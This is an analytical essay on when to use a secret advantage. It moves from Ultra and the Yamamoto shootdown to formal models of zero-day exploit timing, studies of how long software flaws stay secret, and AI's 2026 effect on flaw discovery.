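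Secrecy also delayed the repair of the Allies' own ciphers. The Germans read Allied convoy signals well into 1943 by breaking Naval Cipher No. 3, which the British and Americans shared. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a chapter of a wartime US Navy study, describes how American analysts began to suspect this on 18 February 1943, after U-boat headquarters had rearranged three groups of boats within half an hour, in time to attack convoy ON 166. To prove it, the analysts needed a German message containing something that could only have come from a particular Allied signal. Such details appeared only in messages for officers, which the Germans enciphered twice. The analysts also had no access to the Allied signals about convoy routes, so they had nothing to compare the German messages with.

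In mid-May the Americans read three revealing messages, obtained the convoy files and found the signals that the Germans had read. The Allies replaced the cipher in June. The British had recorded earlier cases, but nobody acted on them, and the two navies' communications were so tangled that no one seemed to know which messages had gone out in which cipher. The restrictions that protected Ultra had also kept people from putting together the evidence that the Germans were reading Allied signals. The German navy similarly forbade its staff to mention decrypts as a source in messages to U-boats. If they had followed that rule more carefully, the Americans might never have proved that the Germans were reading the signals.

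The Soviet Union received less from Ultra than it could have used. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park knew from Enigma that the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers, so anything the British passed on might reach Berlin. The British sent Moscow summaries and claimed that the information came from senior German officers through Switzerland. Churchill wanted to send more, but the officials responsible for Ultra resisted. For a short time in 1943, a Soviet agent at Bletchley Park handed over actual decrypts, so the Soviets must have realized where the summaries came from.

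### Did Britain sacrifice Coventry or Crete?

The best-known story about the harm done by keeping Ultra secret concerns the German air raid on Coventry on 14 November 1940, which killed more than 500 people. Winterbotham wrote in *The Ultra Secret* (1974) that a decrypt had named the city that afternoon, and that Churchill decided not to take special measures to protect it for fear of exposing Ultra. Kahn warns that the book contains errors, as is natural for a work written almost entirely from memory.

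The surviving reports do not support this story. The website Ghost Bombers quotes the Ultra report issued at 2:40 the next morning, when the raid had been under way for hours. It gave a possible start time for radio transmissions for that night's target, but included the line "No details of target yet available." If the British had found the target by tracing the radio beams that guided the German bombers, they could have defended it without exposing any decrypt. Hinsley dismissed all claims that Ultra had been of value during the Blitz in his lecture *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992).

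Crete is harder to judge. In May 1941 decrypts gave the British full details of a German plan to attack the island from the air, and the Germans still captured it. The New Zealand general Bernard Freyberg commanded the defence. His son Paul later argued that the general had wanted to strengthen the airfield at Maleme, which proved decisive, but was not allowed to act on Ultra without another source. Some historians, including Antony Beevor, think the general misread the intelligence and worried too much about an invasion by sea.

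People at Bletchley Park felt strongly that commanders had misused their work. By 1993 Hinsley thought this judgment might be wrong, since the defenders had at least inflicted heavy losses on the Germans. He did not mention the security rule as a reason for the defeat. Freyberg's son may be right that the rule influenced his father, but Freyberg had his own reason not to move troops, because he expected a landing from the sea.

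### The attack on Admiral Yamamoto

In April 1943 American codebreakers read a message containing the travel plans of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of the Japanese fleet. It gave the route, timetable and size of the fighter escort for his upcoming tour of bases in the Solomon Islands. American fighters could intercept him, but the Japanese might then realize that someone had read the message.

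The decision fell to Admiral Chester Nimitz, the US commander in the Pacific. Station HYPO's *Admiral Yamomoto Shoot Down Memo from ADM Wenger* (2026) notes that President Roosevelt may have approved the attack, but no official record of an order exists. Nimitz consulted his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton. According to HistoryNet, Nimitz accepted the risk because he thought Japan had nobody of similar stature to replace Yamamoto. He and Layton prepared a cover story that Australian coastwatchers hidden in the jungle near Rabaul had reported the flight. Nimitz also asked that the operation "appear fortuitous".

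Eighteen fighters took off on 18 April, and Yamamoto was killed. A single interception is easier to put down to luck than eight out of ten, as long as nobody explains it. Another HistoryNet article says that talkative Americans, including the pilots, risked giving away the codebreaking. Official records treated the attack as a routine air battle, and the South Pacific WWII Museum says that the American public learned of the death only when Japan announced it a month later. An earlier American announcement would have shown that the attackers knew who was on board.

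Japan kept using codes that the Americans could read after the attack, but that does not settle whether Nimitz was right to take the risk. He endangered a source that might save many ships in order to kill one commander. The Allied rules of 1944 would have allowed a similar attack if the Americans had arranged suitable camouflage, but the target's value alone would not have been enough.

### Silence until 1974

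The Americans did not keep the Yamamoto secret for long. On 10 September 1945, days after Japan surrendered, the N.Z. Press Association's *Yamamoto's End* reported from New York that the Americans had broken the Japanese code and known his route. The British kept quiet about Enigma for almost thirty years. According to the Macfilos article, its writer's father, who had served in a special liaison unit, would say only that he had done "intelligence work" in the air force.

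In 1945, British officials had two main reasons for keeping Ultra secret. They did not want future enemies to learn how vulnerable their ciphers might be, and they did not want the Germans to claim that they had not been fairly beaten. Experience supported the first reason, because British memoirs and leaked decrypts had helped persuade Germany to improve its ciphers in the 1920s. Another common explanation is that some governments went on using Enigma or similar machines. West Germany did not, and according to Meyer, its Foreign Office adopted a more secure machine.

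Parts of the story came out before 1974. A Polish book described the breaking of Enigma in 1967, and the French intelligence officer Gustave Bertrand and the British journalist Malcolm Muggeridge both wrote about it in 1973. But Rohwer (1979) recalls that German naval writers had long believed that the Allies could read Enigma only while they held captured keys. Winterbotham's book made the wider success generally known in 1974. According to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), Germany's wartime code makers accepted only then that the Allies had broken their ciphers.

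Historians then had to revise accounts of the war that had left Ultra out. In *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, Deutsch describes many new claims, including some that Ultra may have helped decide who won. Hinsley rejected these. Britain had survived until June 1941 with little help from Ultra, and he thought the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain would eventually have defeated Germany without it. He also rejected the idea that Ultra made little difference, and estimated that it shortened the war by at least two years and probably four.

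Hinsley's best evidence comes from particular campaigns. U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June 1941, but 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year, when Bletchley Park was reading their messages. He cites a calculation that reading the messages saved about 350 ships. He also believed that Ultra alone kept Rommel out of Egypt in the summer of 1942. But at the battle of Alamein that autumn, the British advantage of about five to one in tanks and aircraft mattered more. When the Allies defeated the U-boats in 1943, new radar, long-range aircraft and escort carriers were also essential.

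To estimate how many years Ultra took off the war, Hinsley had to imagine what the Allies would have done if these campaigns had gone worse. He argued that heavier shipping losses, or the loss of Egypt, would have delayed the invasion of France until 1946 or later, by which time Germany would have finished its coastal defences and brought new submarines and jet aircraft into service. He mostly left out the atomic bomb because he considered its effect too speculative. But when a listener asked about it in 1993, he said the chance of the Allies using it on Germany would have been "quite high". The United States had the bomb by the summer of 1945, and if the bomb had ended the war in Europe that year, Ultra would have shortened the war by months rather than years.

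## When should an advantage be used if using it destroys it?

When Admiral Nimitz considered the attack on Yamamoto, he had to weigh killing one commander against the risk of losing everything his codebreakers might read in the future. Governments face a similar choice with spies, new weapons and software exploits. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, looked for a general rule in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979). He observed that a government can usually surprise an opponent only by risking the means of surprise, so it has to decide whether the occasion is worth it.

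His rule is to wait until the stakes are high enough. A double agent is a spy whom the enemy trusts but who works for the other side. Under this rule, his controllers would have him send harmless truths until a lie could decide a campaign, instead of using him for a small lie this week. The occasion must also suit the resource, so a surprise involving tanks is of little use in a battle fought mainly in the air.

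Axelrod illustrated the rule with a die. Each roll sets the current stakes, and the player must pay to stay in the game while waiting for a higher one. A player who acts on any roll can expect to win $7 in total. Acting only on a three or higher raises that to $8.25, but a player who holds out for a six can expect to lose $3, because waiting costs more than the sixes bring in.

If opponents save their surprises for important occasions, their behaviour in quiet times is a poor guide to what they will do in a crisis. Axelrod warned that leaders may be most overconfident in their predictions just when the stakes become large. He also suggested writing treaties so that the stages of a troop withdrawal, for example, matter about equally and neither side has a decisive moment to save a surprise for.

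### Stealth and persistence

The main risk of waiting to use a software exploit is that the flaw may disappear. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) adapts the earlier model to this problem. It divides time into periods, such as years. In each period, the holder learns the current stakes, s, but knows only how likely different stakes are in later periods. The holder chooses a threshold, T, and uses the exploit whenever s is at least T.

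G(T) is the average gain from using the exploit when the threshold for using it is T. A higher threshold raises this average but makes use less frequent. Stealth, S, is the probability that the exploit will still work next year if the holder uses it now, and persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work if the holder waits. The discount factor, w, reflects a preference for earlier gains. With w = 0.9, a gain next year counts 90% as much as the same gain today.

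Let V be the value of having the exploit at the start of a year, before learning the stakes. If the stakes reach the threshold, the holder gains G(T) on average. With probability S the exploit survives and is worth V again next year, so this branch is worth G(T) + wSV. If the stakes fall short, the holder gains nothing yet but keeps the exploit with probability P, which is worth wPV. Weighting each branch by its probability gives

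V = Pr(s ≥ T)[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]wPV.

V appears on both sides because the holder faces the same choice every year until the exploit stops working. Moving all the terms in V to the left and dividing gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)].

The best threshold is the one that makes V largest.

Suppose that a fair die sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9 and S is 0.2, so that using the exploit usually destroys it. The value then depends on the threshold and on persistence as follows:

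| Use it on a roll of | Chance each year | Average gain | V if P = 0.9 | V if P = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 | 3.5 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 2 or more | 5/6 | 4.0 | 4.66 | 4.14 |
| 3 or more | 2/3 | 4.5 | 4.92 | 3.80 |
| 4 or more | 1/2 | 5.0 | 4.95 | 3.23 |
| 5 or more | 1/3 | 5.5 | 4.58 | 2.41 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6.0 | 3.39 | 1.34 |

The holder does best to wait for a four or more when persistence is high, but to use the exploit at once when persistence is low, since it will probably be gone by next year. The first row is the same in both columns because persistence doesn't matter to a holder who never waits.

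Using the exploit today lowers the chance of having it next year from P to S, an expected loss of w(P − S)V. The holder should use it when the stakes exceed that loss, which explains the thresholds. With high persistence the loss is 0.9 × 0.7 × 4.95 = 3.12, so the holder should wait for a roll of at least four. With low persistence it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 4.27 = 0.38, so any roll is high enough.

High stealth also favours early use. If S rises to 0.8 while P stays at 0.9, the exploit's value rises to 12.58, but the expected future value lost by using it falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 12.58 = 1.13, and the best threshold drops to two. The holder should therefore use the more valuable exploit at lower stakes, because it will probably still work afterwards. Greater persistence also makes an exploit more valuable but raises the threshold.

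Rare, very important events make waiting more attractive. Suppose the faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With P = 0.9 and S = 0.2, the holder should now wait for 16 or 32, which gives a value of 20.0, compared with 12.8 for immediate use. International politics may resemble this second die, since a war matters far more than an ordinary year. A criminal who sells stolen credit card numbers faces about the same stakes every day, so Axelrod and Iliev conclude that he should use an exploit as soon as possible and for as long as possible.

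### Four cases that fit too easily

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to three cyber operations. They argue that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably had low persistence because it relied on four zero-days. It also had good stealth, and the stakes were high while Iran did not yet have a nuclear weapon. All three factors favoured early use.

Their second case is the attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which they attribute to Iran. It spread to 30,000 workstations but did not reach the isolated networks that ran critical infrastructure. The attack had little stealth, since the company noticed it promptly and had largely cleaned up within days. Mistakes in the code suggested haste. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the timing to high stakes, since Iran presumably wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive after Stuxnet.

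Chinese espionage against American companies, which China denies, is harder to explain. The stakes were not especially high, and alert targets often caught the intruders. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected its methods to become useless soon, or to go unnoticed by careless targets.

These are weak tests. High stakes, low persistence or high stealth can each explain early use, and because the paper never assigns numbers to them, whichever one suits the case can be chosen. The paper's evidence that Stuxnet had low persistence is also doubtful. As a benchmark, it cites a finding that people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of serious browser flaws in three years. If each of Stuxnet's four flaws had a 5% chance of rediscovery in three years, the chance of all four surviving a given year would be about 93%. Windows flaws may have been easier to find, and updates could have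 removed them by chance, but relying on four flaws does not by itself make persistence low.

In all three operations, the advantage was also used early. Outsiders can't study an exploit that a government is still keeping secret and in reserve, so published cases will tend to leave out governments that wait.

Axelrod and Iliev include a case in which a government went against their model's advice. In September 2010, after Japan detained a Chinese trawler captain, China stopped exporting rare earths, minerals that electronics makers need. China supplied 97% of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. In the model's terms, this was a resource with high persistence and low stealth, and Axelrod and Iliev judge that China should have saved it for something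 more important. This is reasonable advice, but if they count early use as a success in three cases and a mistake in the fourth, the cases cannot show whether governments follow the model.

### What if nobody can measure the quantities?

In *Timing of cyberattacks*, a 2014 discussion on the Cryptography mailing list, one contributor complained that nobody could reliably estimate any of the model's quantities. He noted that the paper included no analysis of how much an error would matter, and asked whether it was a hoax.

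In the die example, a holder who believes persistence is 0.3 when it is really 0.9 uses the exploit at once, which reduces its value from 4.95 to 4.27, a loss of 14%. The opposite mistake is worse, because a holder who waits for a four when persistence is really 0.3 gets 3.23 instead of 4.27, a loss of 24%. With the second die, unnecessary haste is the worse mistake, with a loss of 36% compared with 18% for unnecessary waiting. A planner who cannot estimate persistence therefore cannot assume that one kind of mistake is safer, and needs at least a rough idea of how much the rare events matter.

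Axelrod claimed less for the model than this criticism assumes. In the University of Michigan's *University researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack*, he described developing concepts for a new field as one of the main contributions. A commander can't use the model to decide whether to act on a particular day, but it does show that stealth and persistence have opposite effects on timing, which is easy to miss without the algebra.

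Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that "stakes" are too vague, since politicians in a tense situation may treat every event as high-stakes. They also argue that tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's, whereas Axelrod and Iliev treat each year's stakes as independent. Their most practical objection is that the model doesn't explicitly account for losses, such as the damage to relations with Germany when the reported American bugging of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone came out.

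Their alternative asks for a date of first use, τ, instead of a threshold. In its simplest form, the weapon brings a gain G in every period while it works undetected, and a loss L, which is a negative number, in every period after its discovery. Its value is

V(τ) = (wP)^τ G + Σ w^t [G S^(t−τ) + L(1 − S^(t−τ))],

where the sum covers all periods t after τ. The first term is the gain on the day of use, if the weapon has survived that long. The sum adds later gains and losses, according to the chance that the target has noticed by then.

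Paulson and Griffin prove that when gains and losses are constant, the holder should use the weapon immediately or never. The value of using it at time τ is V(τ) = w^τ(P^τ G + K), where G and K are fixed. Waiting makes both w^τ and P^τ smaller, so delay can only reduce the value if G + K is positive, and no date makes the weapon worth using if G + K is negative.

This result assumes that a better occasion never comes, but the chance of one is the main reason for waiting in Axelrod's model. Paulson and Griffin therefore also let the gain rise or fall at random by a fixed step each period, and ran 10,000 simulations over ten periods. The best time to use the advantage was usually the last period when the step was 5, and around the first period when it was 50. But they picked the best time in each simulation after seeing how the gain had moved, while a real commander has to decide without knowing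 how it will move.

Paulson and Griffin also reconsider the same four cases, now with numbers. For Saudi Aramco, they set stealth at 0.4 and the loss at 2 per period, and find that immediate use makes sense in the constant version only if the gain exceeds about 11. They conclude that Iran must have perceived its gains as very large or very uncertain. This infers Iran's beliefs from its decision, so it cannot also show that the model explains the decision. For Chinese espionage, immediate use is best in the constant version but almost never in the random version with small steps. The constant version cannot represent the rare-earths case, where waiting was likely to bring larger gains, so they use a random version in which gains are more likely to rise than fall, and conclude that China acted too soon.

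### An opponent who can find the same flaw

In all these models, the opponent only notices an attack or patches a flaw with some fixed probability. In an actual conflict, the opponent may be looking for the same flaw and planning to use it. *A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace* (Schramm, Alderson and colleagues, 2012) analyses two players who search for a single exploit, each with some chance of finding it in every period. A player who has it can attack, which ends the game, or wait and develop a more damaging weapon. The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

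If both players know the exploit, both attack immediately. If one expected to gain by waiting longer, the other would lose by it and would attack to prevent the loss.

A player who alone knows the exploit may do better to wait. Waiting one more period improves the weapon by some amount, but the rival may find the flaw in the meantime and attack with a new weapon of its own. As long as the improvements do not grow over time and the rival's chance of discovery does not fall, the player should wait while

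improvement from one more period > rival's chance of discovery × value of the rival's new weapon.

In one of the paper's examples, the weapon's value rises by 1 each period until it reaches 5. The rival has a 0.2 chance of discovery and would start with a weapon worth 1, so the expected loss from waiting is only 0.2 per period and the player should develop the weapon fully. If the rival's first weapon were worth 6, the expected loss would be 1.2 and the player should attack immediately.

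The paper's conclusion that "success requires rapid action" refers to institutional delay. It is based on a player whose own rules forbid attacking, patching or developing anything for a fixed time after discovering a flaw. In the paper's example, a player delayed by more than nine periods could not get back to even terms, however good it became at finding flaws. A government could avoid that handicap by starting development immediately, even if it then waited years to attack.

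Schramm and colleagues assume that each player knows at once when the other has found the exploit. In practice, those who hold an exploit seldom know this. A cautious government might attack because it fears that its rival has found the exploit too, even when the rival has not.

### When a replacement is cheap

Axelrod and Iliev assume that the holder has one exploit and cannot get another. States have many and can make or buy more, so losing one does not necessarily end their access to a target.

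Hausken and Welburn (2020), in *A Two-Period Game Theoretic Model of Zero-Day Attacks with Stockpiling*, allow for this. An attacker can make exploits in the first period, to use immediately or to store, and can make more in the second. A defender chooses how much to spend on protection in each period. The attacker should stockpile only if

cost of an exploit now ≤ discount factor × share of value it keeps × cost of an exploit later.

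Suppose an exploit costs $100,000 to make today and keeps 80% of its value in storage, and the discount factor is 0.9. Storing it is worthwhile only if making a new one later would cost at least $100,000 / (0.8 × 0.9), or about $139,000. If the attacker expects the cost to fall to $50,000, storing one today isn't worthwhile. But if exploits are much cheaper today than they will be later, an attacker may stockpile so many that the defender gives up protecting the target in the second period.

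In this game only the change in cost matters. If exploits cost the same in both periods, the attacker still has no reason to stockpile, whether that cost is high or low, because the attacker can always make more when needed. The holder in Axelrod and Iliev's model never can.

A small change to the earlier model covers cases between these assumptions. Suppose that a holder who loses an exploit can pay c to have a replacement ready by the start of the next year. If the replacement is worth buying, losing the exploit means paying c instead of losing V, and the expected loss from using it becomes w(P − S)c. With P = 0.9 and S = 0.2, this is 0.63c. If a replacement costs 4, the holder should use the exploit on a roll of three or more, and if it costs 3, on a roll of two or more. If it costs less than about 1.6, the holder should use the exploit on any roll.

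The ability to make exploits becomes more valuable at the same time. With c = 1, a holder who starts with one exploit, uses an exploit every year and replaces it when necessary can expect a total value of 27.8. Waiting for a four or more each time would yield about 21. Saving the exploit was the best policy when it was irreplaceable, but now it reduces the expected total by about a quarter.

This works only if the replacement gives access to the same target. An exploit for a web browser does not replace one for the control system of a particular factory. Axelrod and Iliev also distinguish a single zero-day from the full set of resources an operation may need, which can include an insider. Using one exploit may also make the target more vigilant and lead it to find others. A large collection is therefore less secure than it looks if the exploits have similar weaknesses or depend on the same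 way in.

Making flaws easier to find also reduces persistence, because other people can find the same ones. In 2014, when the most valuable exploits reportedly sold for more than $100,000, Axelrod and Iliev predicted that a growing market would increase rediscovery, leading holders to use exploits sooner and buyers to pay less for them. AI could strengthen both effects. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) notes that AI may make attacks more profitable by reducing the cost of turning flaws into working exploits, though a larger supply of exploits may lower their price.

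There is still little evidence of how far this has gone. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines companies in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to a model that is good at finding flaws. Attackers were not using the additional flaws these companies found, and the number of zero-day attacks had not changed. However, the companies together have only about four zero-days a month, and attackers had developed most of their exploits before the project began, so six months of data could easily fail to show a real fall in persistence.

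Cheaper exploits may also matter less to attackers than the models suggest. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that attackers often rely on known, unpatched flaws. According to figures it cites from the telecoms company Verizon, attackers exploited software flaws in 20% of breaches and abused login credentials in 22%.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that the older models are also limited because they treat each side's abilities as fixed. When attackers and defenders use the same AI model, its developer changes both sides' abilities by deciding who gets it first. In their game, giving defenders the AI model early helps them, but releasing it to everyone at once does not, because defenders still have to test a patch and wait for users to install it. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper uses a panel of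 language models to estimate how quickly each side could work.

Giving defenders early access to a better AI model makes a zero-day that someone already holds less likely to keep working if it goes unused. General release later makes replacements easier to obtain. Both changes lower the threshold for using the exploit, so a holder who knows that defenders are about to get the model has a reason to use the exploit before then.

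## How long do undisclosed software flaws stay secret?

Whether a government should keep a software flaw secret or have it repaired depends largely on how long the flaw will last and how likely someone else is to find it. A flaw is more useful to the government the longer it lasts, but rediscovery exposes the government's own citizens to attack. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that if flaws last long enough and rediscovery is rare enough, US officials who review them in good faith would seldom vote to disclose one.

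Other people may have found a flaw that has stayed secret for years, since a criminal who finds it may also keep quiet. A flaw that lasts only a short time can be harmless to the public if a routine rewrite of the code removes it.

Two groups of researchers tried to measure these things in 2017 and got quite different results. Both studied flaws from before AI models were any good at finding them, so their figures are now useful mainly as a baseline.

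### A private collection of exploits

Ablon and Bogart, of the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, obtained records of 207 exploits from a private group they call BUSBY. The records covered 2002 to 2016, and Ablon and Bogart thought the collection fairly typical of what a capable state might hold. By March 2016, about 40% of the exploits relied on flaws that had become public, including eight that the group itself had revealed. Another 10% no longer worked on current versions because the code had been rewritten. About a third were still secret in products that their makers maintained, and 6% were in abandoned products that would never be patched. The status of the rest was uncertain.

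Averaging the lifespans of only the flaws that had become public would underestimate how long flaws stay secret, because the longest-lived ones were still secret. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, a method common in medical research, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. A flaw that the group found in 2013 and that was still secret in 2016 counts as having lasted at least three years. For each age, the method calculates what share of the flaws known to have lasted that long stayed secret until the next age. Multiplying the shares up to a given age gives the chance that a flaw stays secret that long.

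This was possible for 127 exploits. A quarter of them lasted less than 1.51 years, half less than 5.07 years, and a quarter more than 9.53 years. To estimate the mean, Ablon and Bogart had to extend the curve beyond their data, so they assumed a constant risk of discovery. They arrived at 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8.

The researchers found no reliable way to tell which flaws would last. The operating system, the type of mistake and the availability of the source code made no statistically significant difference, though 127 exploits may be too few to show one. One team of exploit developers preferred its flaws to last only 18 months, so that customers would need new ones.

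### From a mean life to yearly persistence

Axelrod and Iliev's timing model uses persistence, an unused exploit's chance of lasting another year, instead of a mean life. With a constant risk, it is easy to convert one into the other. A mean life of 6.9 years is 2,521 days, so the chance of losing the flaw on any one day is 1 in 2,521. The chance of keeping it for a whole year is

P = (1 − 1/2,521)³⁶⁵ ≈ e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 0.87.

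The confidence interval for the mean life gives a persistence between 0.83 and 0.89. In the earlier example with the ordinary die (stealth 0.2, discount factor 0.9), a holder with a persistence of 0.87 should use the exploit on a roll of three or more, though waiting for at least a four is almost as good.

A constant risk also means that a flaw that has been secret for five years is as likely to last another year as one found yesterday. This is roughly true of the RAND exploits. A quarter of them were gone in 1.51 years, which implies a yearly survival rate of 0.83. The rate was 0.89 from then until half were gone, and 0.86 from then until three-quarters were gone. New flaws were slightly less likely to last a year, perhaps because other people found the easy ones first.

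Ablon and Bogart left two groups of exploits out of this calculation. Including exploits that stopped working after code was rewritten would lower the estimated persistence, and including those in abandoned products would raise it.

### Why the estimates of rediscovery differ

Ablon and Bogart also calculated that outsiders would find and disclose a median of 5.76% of a stockpile in a year, if the holder regularly removed flaws that had become public.

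A yearly loss of 5.76% is hard to reconcile with the flaws' mean life, because at that rate they would last about 17 years on average. A persistence of 0.87 implies a yearly loss of about 13%. The lower figure comes from a larger set of 192 exploits, which included flaws lost in rewrites and flaws of uncertain status. It is also a median of the yearly rates, so it doesn't reflect how bad the worst years were. This problem is more obvious over 30-day windows, where the median loss was zero even though about 40% of the flaws became public over the full 14 years. A holder planning for losses would do better to use 13%.

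*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 records of flaws, mostly serious ones, that people had reported to software makers. The flaws were in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. The paper counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties reported it before the public learned of it, usually through a patch. By this definition, 340 flaws, or 12.7%, were rediscovered. The rate was 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

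Duplicate reports were difficult to count. In the first version of the paper, some of the Chrome duplicates were flaws that Google's automated testing system, or a single person, had reported twice. Herr and colleagues had also combined their rediscovery rates with an estimate of how many flaws the NSA held, and suggested that rediscovery of those flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. In October 2017 they corrected the duplicates and dropped the NSA calculation, because nobody outside government knew enough about what the agency held.

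Duplicates can also go unrecorded. In 2014 a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL that had gone unnoticed for years, within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so the 12.7% figure leaves out one of the best-known cases of rediscovery.

Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from the groups they compared. Herr and colleagues compared people who searched the same popular programs and all reported the flaws they found, often for a reward, while Ablon and Bogart compared a private group with the public. They suggest that private researchers look for different flaws and rely more on manual analysis and less on automated testing.

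The two studies also measured different periods. Ablon and Bogart measured from when the private group found a flaw, which might be years before anyone else examined that code. Herr and colleagues measured from when someone first reported the flaw, when other people were often examining the same code. More than 60% of the Chrome and Android duplicates arrived within a month. In 2015, for example, after a security company announced serious flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that handles media files, researchers reported several related flaws more than once. But Herr and colleagues stopped counting when a patch came out, which for an open-source project could be within a week, so they missed anyone who would have found the flaw later.

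Neither study could detect cases where two governments secretly held the same flaw, because neither government would report it. This is the overlap that matters most to officials deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. Ablon and Bogart thought the rate could be higher than their own figure if governments search in similar ways, or lower if each stops looking once it has a few ways into a target.

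They also set out a case for keeping flaws secret when rediscovery is rare. If it is rare because a program has thousands of flaws, repairing one protects users very little. If it is rare because the flaws are very hard to find, an enemy probably won't find the same one. The opposing argument is that even a small chance of rediscovery can be too high when the flaw affects hospitals or banks. Of 100 such flaws, others would find about 6 in a year at the lower rate and 13 at the higher one, and any one of these could do enough damage to outweigh what the government learned from the rest.

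### What AI had changed by 2026

Greig (2026), in *Google*, cites figures from the company's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, showing that monthly disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. By then attackers had exploited 141 of the year's flaws, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average of exploited flaws rose by about two-thirds. The group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how quickly people find and exploit flaws, and which types they find.

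Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that flaws found by AI are more likely than others to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine from a distance. Attackers usually want this ability most, so AI is probably finding some of the flaws that governments would like to keep secret.

There is less evidence that attackers are using AI to find new zero-days. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first case the company had identified of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker had planned to use it widely, but Google thought that finding it early might have prevented this. By September, Google's analysts attributed the rise in exploitation to attackers building exploits faster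 rather than to "a flood of new zero-days". *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers using teams of AI agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions.

*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a more reassuring finding from the security company VulnCheck, whose researcher said AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. But 1% is not a low rate for software flaws. If disclosures never fell below January's level, Google's figures cover at least 40,000 flaws in eight months, of which attackers exploited at most 0.35%. The two companies may count exploitation differently, so this doesn't prove that attackers prefer the flaws AI finds, but the 1% figure alone is no evidence that they avoid them.

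### Faster discovery and slow patching

Google's counts do not include how many of the newly disclosed flaws someone was already keeping secret. The RAND estimate can at least be used to calculate how faster discovery would affect a stockpile. If outsiders become twice as likely to find any given flaw, its mean life halves. The last column of the table uses the same die, stealth and discount factor as before.

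| Outsiders' rate of discovery | Mean life | Chance of lasting a year | Still secret after three years, out of 100 | Use it on a roll of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the RAND data | 6.9 years | 0.87 | 65 | 3 or more |
| Twice as high | 3.5 years | 0.75 | 42 | 3 or more |
| Five times as high | 1.4 years | 0.48 | 11 | 2 or more |
| Ten times as high | 0.7 years | 0.23 | 1 | 1 or more |

Disclosures doubled in 2026, but that doesn't necessarily put stockpiles in the second row. Many of the new reports may concern programs that no government wants to break into, so the risk to a typical stockpiled flaw may have risen by less than disclosures did. The risk could also have risen by more. If private collections lasted because skilled people found flaws by hand that automated testing missed, those collections are vulnerable to AI models that can also read and reason about code.

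Widely available tools probably increase rediscovery too. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered when both an outside researcher and Google's testing system found it, and they pointed out that criminals can also use common tools. People who run the same AI model on the same program will presumably find some of the same flaws. Different models' findings may also overlap, since two laboratories separately found cryptographic weaknesses within months of each other.

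A new model could also expose many flaws at once. If a government holds 20 flaws and each has a 13.5% chance of becoming public this year, it should expect to lose two or three. The chance of losing ten or more is about 1 in 10,000 if the losses are independent, but they are not independent if thousands of people start using a better model in the same month. Something similar may have happened to BUSBY, whose flaws from 2010 fared worse than those from any other year. Ablon and Bogart suggest that new defences introduced from 2011 might explain this.

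A flaw stays useful to attackers after it becomes public if users are slow to install the patch. Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to work out what mistake the maker corrected. They can then write an exploit and use it on anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Google's analysts think attackers may find it easier to have AI do this than to look for new zero-days.

AI helps attackers by saving time. In the RAND data, developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they had found into a working exploit. If attackers need 22 days after a patch comes out and a company takes 60 days to install it, the attackers have 38 days to break in. If AI reduces their work to one day, they have 59. Some owners take far longer to patch their machines, or never do. Ablon and Bogart cite research showing that the Conficker worm was still on nearly a million machines six years after its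 discovery and the release of a patch. When a government's secret flaw becomes public, the government and anyone else can still use it against unpatched machines.

Faster discovery may eventually make software safer. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects developers to make AI flaw-finding part of how they write code, which would make that code harder to exploit than ever. Until then, he sees a "critical window of risk" while defenders repair existing software. The flaws left after these repairs will tend to be ones current AI models miss, so they may last longer than the table indicates, at least until a better model comes out.

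## What happened when Stuxnet and the NSA's hacking tools escaped?

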